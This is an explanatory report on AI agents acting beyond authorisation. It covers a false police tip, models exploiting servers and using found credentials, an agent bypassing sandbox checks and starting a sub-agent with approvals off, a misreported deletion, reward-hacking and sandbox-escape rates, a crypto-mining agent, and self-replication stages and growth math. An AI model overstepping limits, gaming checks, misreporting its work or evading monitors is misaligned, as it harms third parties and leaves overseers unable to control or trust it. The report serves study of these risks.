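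The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it among the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This was luck for Anthropic, which didn't run the spam filter. If the tip had got through, it might have wasted hours of a detective's time or sent police looking for a person who didn't exist.

### Working around restrictions

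Most of the other cases began when a model ran into an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's software and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found but hadn't been given to query the system behind a local government's property map. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic also found models getting around limits in their own page-loading tool.

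Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is hard to train away because users want an agent that tries another route when a page fails to load. The model has to distinguish a broken link from a deliberate restriction, and in these cases it either failed to do so or recognised the restriction and went ahead anyway.

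The false tip doesn't fit this explanation, as nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was just producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says its view of the cases may change. Fortune describes a separate incident that looks more like the false tip, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. These are apparently the visa forms mentioned in Stan (2026), *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Better training against persistence might do nothing to prevent cases like these, in which the model treats a real form as part of an exercise.

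Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the cases found so far to have "minimal real-world impact" and said that, as far as it knew, none involved customer data. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins at outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. Claude Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

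The judgement that the impact was minimal is plausible for the cases Anthropic described. But it comes from the company responsible, and outsiders can't check it for organisations that Anthropic hasn't named. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight, welcomed the voluntary disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all of the cases in testing. That test was necessary but easy to pass, since the developers already knew what the tools had to block. Anthropic conceded that, at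 least in the short term, training models to behave well isn't enough by itself. Egress controls, which limit the outside addresses a program can contact, are one alternative that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Someone who lets an agent work unsupervised in their own inbox has chosen to take a risk, benefits if it goes well and can switch the agent off. The Philadelphia police hadn't chosen the risk, didn't know an agent was involved until Anthropic told them, and had nothing to gain from the test. Victims and their families were even further removed from the decision. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," the department said in its statement.

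The person who decides how much autonomy to allow an agent may not count other people's losses. Suppose that approving an agent's actions takes up $5 of a user's time each day, and prevents $1 of expected harm to the user and $20 of expected harm to website owners. A user who considers only their own costs will turn approvals off, which saves them $4 a day but exposes website owners to another $20 of expected harm. The user could choose too much autonomy even if they estimated the risks perfectly. Experienced users' comfort with less supervision is therefore weak evidence that outsiders are safe.

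Website owners can't provide the missing supervision. When they receive a form, they often can't tell whether a person or a program sent it. They can add spam filters, logins and fees, but these make the site less convenient for everyone, and some of the models in Anthropic's disclosure got past such barriers. A police tip line is especially exposed because it has to be easy for a frightened witness to use anonymously.

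Outsiders also differ from users in law. A user who accepts an AI company's terms may give up some right to complain, but that contract doesn't normally take away a third party's rights. Laws against unauthorised access to computers generally depend on the permission of whoever controls the system, so a user can't authorise an agent to enter a state agency's database. A working token doesn't prove that this permission was given. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, similarly says that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

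However, it can be hard to say who is legally responsible. Giving false information to the police is usually a crime only if the person knows it is false, and no one at Anthropic wrote the tip or knew about it at the time. A negligence claim would instead depend on whether the company took reasonable care. It would be relevant that the instructions didn't mention form submissions and that 72 days passed before discovery, but the claimant would also have to show that they had suffered a loss.

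There is a reasonable objection to giving third parties too strong a veto. Anyone who puts up a public website expects strangers to visit it, and for decades search engines have sent programs to read websites without asking each owner. People, too, submit plenty of nonsense through public forms. If agents needed explicit consent to load any page, they could hardly use the web.

But the owner's implied permission doesn't extend equally to everything an agent might do. People publish pages for others to read, and a single visit places almost no burden on the owner. A tip form is meant only for people who may know something, so an agent with no information shouldn't fill it in. A fee or a login explicitly excludes anyone who hasn't paid or been given access. On these grounds, an agent could open public pages unsupervised but would need a person's approval before submitting a form, and it should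 stop at a fee or a login unless it has the right to go further. Its user would still be exposed to prompt injection, because reading a page is enough to create that risk.

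## What can go wrong when an agent chooses its own tools?

The rule that an agent may read pages freely but must ask before submitting a form applies to one action at a time. That may be enough for browsing. But an agent with twenty tools can do harm by combining them in a particular order, even when its owner would permit each call on its own.

### Three permitted calls

Suppose a charity tells its agent, "Ask last year's donors to check their details before the spring dinner." The agent may do three things without approval, all of which the charity's staff do every week.

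| Permitted call | Why the charity permits it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Export a report from the donor database | The board needs totals | Saves the names, addresses and gifts of 900 donors in a spreadsheet |
| Upload a file to the public website | Visitors download leaflets and menus | Puts the spreadsheet at a public address |
| Email the mailing list | Donors get a monthly newsletter | Sends all 900 donors the link and asks them to correct their own row |

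The agent has carried out the request, and every donor can now see what the other 899 gave. There was no attacker, and no tool malfunctioned. Anyone on the staff who saw the whole plan would have refused it. Someone approving each call separately might have allowed it, because the second approval request shows only that the agent is about to upload a file called "spring dinner".

The charity judged each tool by its usual inputs. Uploading a menu is harmless, but an earlier step determines what the uploaded file contains. Nobody could vet every combination of tools in advance. Reviewing twenty tools individually takes twenty decisions, but those tools can be called in 8,000 different sequences of three (20 × 20 × 20) and 3.2 million sequences of five, without counting differences in their inputs.

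*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) gives the way tool calls compound as one reason why safety tests for chatbots don't carry over to agents.

### Passwords found along the way

An agent can also have access to more than its list of tools shows. Suppose the charity's shared folder contains an old setup note with the website administrator's password. An agent that reads the note may be able to do anything the administrator can, including deleting the site, even though nobody has changed its list of tools. The administrator's account might also contain the login for the payment system, which could give the agent access to that too. Least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the permissions its task needs, therefore has to cover credentials the agent might find as well as those people grant on purpose.

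An agent is more likely to use such a password if something blocks its normal route. Suppose there are ten possible routes to a forbidden result and developers have an independent 90% chance of closing each one. They then have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of closing all ten. A route left open matters mainly if the agent keeps trying other routes after the first refusal.

Instructions reduce this behaviour but don't end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a warning than without one. Some of those increases could be chance, because each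 model had only 23 runs per prompt, but the overall fall is too large to be chance.

The best-known early case of an agent ignoring such an instruction dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing more without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases that agents work on from the live ones.

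That model is long out of date, but the design lesson still applies. Lemkin's instruction worked only as long as the model followed it, and a separate database would have protected the data even when the model didn't.

People still report similar accidents. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions and 49 involve misuse of credentials, and 121 describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. Like METR's list of incidents, the collection can't show how common these accidents are.

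### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI had trouble with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when staff began using the model internally, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

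In one internal test, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit code publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour getting around sandbox restrictions to do so.

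OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The contest probably benefited from the leak, but if the model had published a customer's confidential code, closing the submission would also have come too late. There was no attacker, but the cause resembles prompt injection because the model prioritized instructions it had read during the task over its user's.

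In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation. An automated check blocked its first attempt, so the model found a way past the check. It was open about this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, which is mildly reassuring because anyone reading along would have known what it was doing. But the check examined actions one at a time, and OpenAI concluded that a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

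OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this over long runs.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
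- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The second change addresses failures caused by lost instructions rather than by persistence. When a long task fills a model's input limit, the surrounding program often replaces earlier text with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then carries on as if nobody had given it.

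OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with its approval checks switched off, which the task didn't require. In another, it entered its owner's other machines for no good reason and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

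These results are encouraging but weak. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and it tested the monitor on the kind of failure that had led it to build one. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck, since two of the three misses might have been more serious if the model's attempts had worked. OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is useful evidence from real work but covers a short period and a limited number of users.

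### Agents of Chaos

OpenAI's model misbehaved while trying to finish its own tasks. Agents with many tools also have to decide whose requests to carry out. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents handle this in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by giving them broad access and inviting people to abuse it.

The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, four with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and the researchers encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own standing instructions, and some had full administrator rights. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents by impersonating people, applying social pressure and planting instructions.

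The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret, then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually proposed wiping its whole local email setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. Its owner had to reinstall the email system by hand, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had reported it deleted. The lack of a narrow deletion tool made the damage worse here, because Ash still had a much broader tool.

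The agents also gave private information to people who had no right to it. Ash sent someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information. Other agents got stuck in wasteful loops or passed unsafe practices on to each other.

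Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating how often such failures happen. A single example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but a study of six agents can't show how common the failures are. It also can't establish which of the two models is safer, because the researchers didn't attack both in the same way. The study records five cases in which the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge the sender of an email.

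The study is weaker evidence about unsupervised work because people started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act alone. The main problem was that agents with powerful tools couldn't reliably tell whose orders to follow. Better scheduling wouldn't fix that, and it would leave the agents exposed to strangers for longer between their owners' visits.

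### How often do current agents break the rules?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This is called reward hacking, or scoring well by means the task's designers did not intend. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

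The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
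| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These gaps are too large to ignore when choosing a model, but as with the prompt injection results, a model can do much worse on particular tasks than its average suggests.

The table isn't a general safety ranking either, since a model that rarely cheats may still be easy to hijack. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on each of four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. They got 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement.

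Anthropic's Siren tests what agents do when they find a way out of a sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes, all inside a stronger one. The prompts may stress urgency, but they never authorise the model to use anything outside its sandbox.

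The test separately measures how often a model reaches outside its sandbox, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without a good justification. The newest Claude models still reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but usually go no further. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. The rate of unjustified use, the strictest measure, was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

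These figures come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting and ran without the safeguards in its products, so they don't measure how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use. In monitored use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, less than a thousandth of that model's 12.7% rate in Siren. The units differ, since one long task can contain hundreds of completions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Siren is more useful for comparing models than for predicting accidents.

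Whether an agent cheats at its task (reward hacking) can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often agents will cheat as a team.

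### Do better models make failures rarer or larger?

The results from Siren are good evidence that training can reduce this kind of misbehaviour. Unjustified use fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, even though the newer model is better at finding flaws in software.

But newer models don't always behave better. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute simulated every action and switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's test, but that may show only that it behaves well on ordinary tasks, or that OpenAI improved the model between the two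 versions.

It is disputed whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour on large ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it does. This view has some experimental support. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A small motive can also have large effects without any change in the model's character. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for the answers to a test.

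The damage an agent can do grows with its capability and access. OpenAI's earlier models wouldn't have leaked anything in the speedrun, because they gave up on the public submission. Until about mid-2025, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by May 2026 such access was routine.

Running more agents or having more damaging failures can therefore cancel the gains from better training. Use of outside credentials and files fell by a factor of about 12.6 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If failures in real work fell by the same factor, the expected loss would still rise if the company then ran 13 times as many agents, if each failure did 13 times as much damage, or if the number of agents and the damage per failure each grew fourfold. The older model would do even more harm with the same access. But a lower failure rate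 is a poor reason to widen access unless somebody has also checked how much damage a failure could now do.

Rare failures are also harder to measure. If a model completes 300 test runs without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean runs. The model might also behave better in tests than in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

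## What changes when an agent can create its own computers?

An agent that only browses or calls tools usually stops when its user closes the session, because it runs on a computer the user controls. An agent that can set up other machines may leave programs running on them after the session ends. For example, a script that watches venues for cancellations on a rented machine keeps running after the user has found a room. It also keeps any logins the agent gave it until somebody deletes the machine or stops paying for it.

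A small machine costs very little to rent, but one that can run an AI model costs more. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the rent for one suitable graphics processor at $1–2 an hour. If an agent starts twenty such machines to finish a job sooner and deletes only nineteen, the one left running will cost its owner about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour.

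The forgotten machine may also be missing from the owner's records. A company normally uses the program that runs its agents to log what they do, and its emergency off-switch stops that program. A new machine has only the logging that its creator sets up. So an agent that configures one in the quickest way can, without meaning to hide anything, create a computer that nobody monitors and the off-switch doesn't reach. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar when it started a second agent with the approval checks turned off.

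An agent that can create its own computers can also take more actions. If it starts fifty copies of itself, it can act fifty times as often, while the number of people watching stays the same. Sometimes making copies is close to what the agent was asked to do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent must keep an AI service available as demand changes, including a harder version in which an automated process keeps shutting parts of the service down to reclaim resources. Starting more copies is a sensible response to heavy demand, but it becomes dangerous when the agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to spread. In an earlier study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure once they had access to a cluster of machines.

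### Who can switch it off

Where an agent's model runs largely determines who can stop the agent. Usually, the rented machine holds only the agent program, which sends text to a model company's computers and receives the next action in reply. The program can't act without these replies, so if the company cancels the program's credential, every copy that relies on it stops at once, whichever country the machines are in. The company can also monitor everything the program sends it.

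A model can instead run on the rented machine, if the machine has the model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training). No model company is then involved, and the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Only someone who controls the host can stop the agent, usually the cloud company or the computer's owner. The cloud company may not notice anything unusual, since many ordinary customers also run rented graphics processors hard all day.

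*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists three ways agents could secretly deploy more agents: by using stolen API keys, by running open-weight models on computers they have broken into, or by copying their own weights out of the developer's systems. The table adds the ordinary, lawful cases.

| How the copy runs | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, on the owner's key | Owner, model company or cloud company | Someone has to notice the copy |
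| Hosted model, on stolen keys | Model company or cloud company | Thirty stolen keys look like thirty customers |
| Open-weight model, on a rented machine | Cloud company, or the owner if it is in their account | The activity looks like ordinary business |
| Open-weight model, on hijacked machines | Each machine's owner | There may be thousands of owners |
| Closed model, on copied weights | Whoever controls the host | The developer's off-switch no longer works |

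A hosted model is therefore much easier to contain, though this advantage may not last through a long incident. An agent program that loses access to one company's model could switch to another's, or download and run an open-weight model.

### Would an agent want more computers?

An agent asked to book a room might collect computers its user never wanted it to have, because computing power helps with almost any task. An agent can search more widely for a proof, win a programming contest or keep a website online more easily with a hundred machines than with one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for this kind of pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes survival, tools and resources among those means.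 *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also points out that, unlike a human thief, an agent becomes more capable as it gets more resources, which makes it easier to get still more.

Training could strengthen the tendency. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, companies reward models for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they find, or at least for convincing the company that they have solved them. Punishing a model for grabbing resources may not fix this. Ngo and colleagues warn that the model could learn to do it discreetly, because grabbing resources often produces good results, which developers reward.

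Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about things like fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish this. Those theorems show that in a simplified model most possible goals favour keeping options open, but developers don't pick an agent's goals at random.

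Others take positions in between. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Gallow's view that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a booking assistant doesn't have.

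These objections weaken the forecast of catastrophe more than the case for limiting provisioning. An agent that rents ten machines when its owner allowed two has put finishing the task slightly ahead of a quota, much as the models in the previous section put finishing ahead of a sandbox rule. It doesn't have to weigh up the fate of humanity to do that. If companies run agents millions of times, a bias is enough to cause trouble of that size. Thorstad also notes that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused for the right moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models understand such limits, but weaker evidence about how they behave during a long task, when nobody asks the question and the quota is one line in a summary of earlier instructions.

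### The ROME case

In one well-known incident, a programming agent called ROME, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model, seems to have taken computing power without being told to. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Each attempt ran in a sandbox with limited network access.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computers to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with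 its training records. The traffic matched particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

The agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and created legal risks for the company. It had also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address that could have let someone control the machine despite the firewall. No one had prompted it to do either. The team added training examples that paired tempting situations with safe responses. It also tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

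Sources disagree about what the agent was trying to achieve, if anything. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, writes that ROME had apparently determined that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to the argument about convergent goals. *Let It Flow* gives little support to the idea that ROME was gathering resources for its work. It says the tasks didn't require these actions and calls them "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, without naming a goal they served. Mining was also an odd way to get more computing power, since it took processors away from the agent's own training, and the paper describes no attempt to spend the proceeds.

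A model that tries many commands in training might start mining simply because it hits on a command it had seen online or runs someone else's code that contains a mining program. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the developers rule out prompt injection and other manipulation. But the paper describes the logs without quoting them and gives no figure for the compute lost, so outsiders can't easily check what happened. ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can misuse computing power that nobody offered it for that purpose, but poor evidence for a drive to acquire resources.

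How the team discovered the mining matters more for provisioning. People had set up all the machines involved, and the alarm came from a firewall that the agent didn't manage. If the agent had been mining on a machine it had rented from another cloud company, Alibaba's firewall would not have detected it.

### From one machine to a population

The extreme case of provisioning is an agent that keeps itself running and makes further copies without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) called this autonomous replication and adaptation. Its test left out the step of stealing weights from a developer so that it would still be useful if a model had already leaked. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a related threat model from 2023 as a loop in which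 an AI system earns revenue, acquires resources, replicates and improves itself, and the larger fleet earns more revenue.

In general terms, an agent would have to get through five stages:

1. **Money.** It earns or steals enough to pay its costs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services.
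2. **Accounts.** It opens or takes over accounts with companies that sell computing, some of which check who their customers are.
3. **Compute.** It rents or hijacks machines powerful enough for the model.
4. **Weights.** It gets a copy of the model onto those machines and starts it. An agent that uses a hosted model needs a working API key instead.
5. **Persistence.** The copy stays online when someone restarts the machine, cancels a password or looks for intruders.

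RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tested simplified versions of these stages separately. Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining resources, copying weights, setting a model up on new machines and keeping it there. In one task, the model had to buy computing power from a cloud company. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups.

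Passing a model if any of its ten attempts succeeds is a generous way of scoring. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts might be realistic for renting a machine, but not for passing an identity check at a company that blocks people who fail.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and compute, but they still struggled to replicate onto the new machines and keep access to them. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would have a 13% chance of passing all four (0.6^4). AISI thought that models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

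*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated autonomous replication as "speculative", based on two studies that disagreed. Pan and colleagues had got a model to copy itself, while RepliBench suggested that models fell short of what replication requires. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the target machine, while RepliBench also tested whether a model could obtain one. The review only covers models up to mid-2025, and later experiments have made it out of date.

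### The newest results

In May 2026, Air and colleagues combined several stages into one test. An agent had to break into a server, install a complete working copy of a model there, and get the copy to answer requests. The table shows success with and without the runs in which models refused.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
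| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model. Their scores therefore measure how well a strong hosted model can set up a weaker one. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the copies could copy themselves again. In one run, after a single initial instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

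Long chains were much less reliable than that run suggests. In the main series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again excluding refusals. With only one attempt at each step, the whole chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries, although a copy that fails can usually try again.

The targets were also easy. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a real company would normally have. The researchers gave the agent the server's address, though it had to find the weakness itself. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are both vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, which few servers on the internet are.

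That obstacle may be shrinking. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap connected devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

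A population of AI replicators on TV boxes might take days to double, but nobody could shut it down from a central point. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems" in its summary line, and computer worms have been spreading from machine to machine for decades. But Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike a worm, could work out how to use a device it had never encountered.

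All of these experiments measure whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations. For now, a self-replicating agent is more likely to come from a person who launches one on purpose.

### How large could a rogue population get?

In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply without anyone controlling them. This was then well beyond what models could do. As late as August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) noted that GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, whereas replication seemed to require tasks lasting weeks. The gap has since narrowed, but it is still doubtful whether a population of rogue agents could grow large. The agents would have to find paying work or victims while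 competing with companies whose agents can advertise openly and sign contracts. They would also have to buy scarce processors without attracting attention.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An agent running there wouldn't need to earn money or open a cloud account, because the processors and the model are already there.

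For a population that has to pay its own way, a simple calculation shows what growth depends on. Suppose that each copy costs $48 a day to run, which is $2 an hour, and earns $60. It then saves $12 a day. Starting another copy costs $120. If the copies pool their savings, a hundred of them save $1,200 a day, enough for ten more, so the population grows by 10% a day. In general:

**daily growth = (earnings − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a copy − share of copies shut down each day**

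With no shutdowns, the growth rate is (60 − 48) ÷ 120 = 0.1 per day, so the population doubles about every seven days (0.69 ÷ 0.1). After ten weeks, the hundred copies would have become about 100,000.

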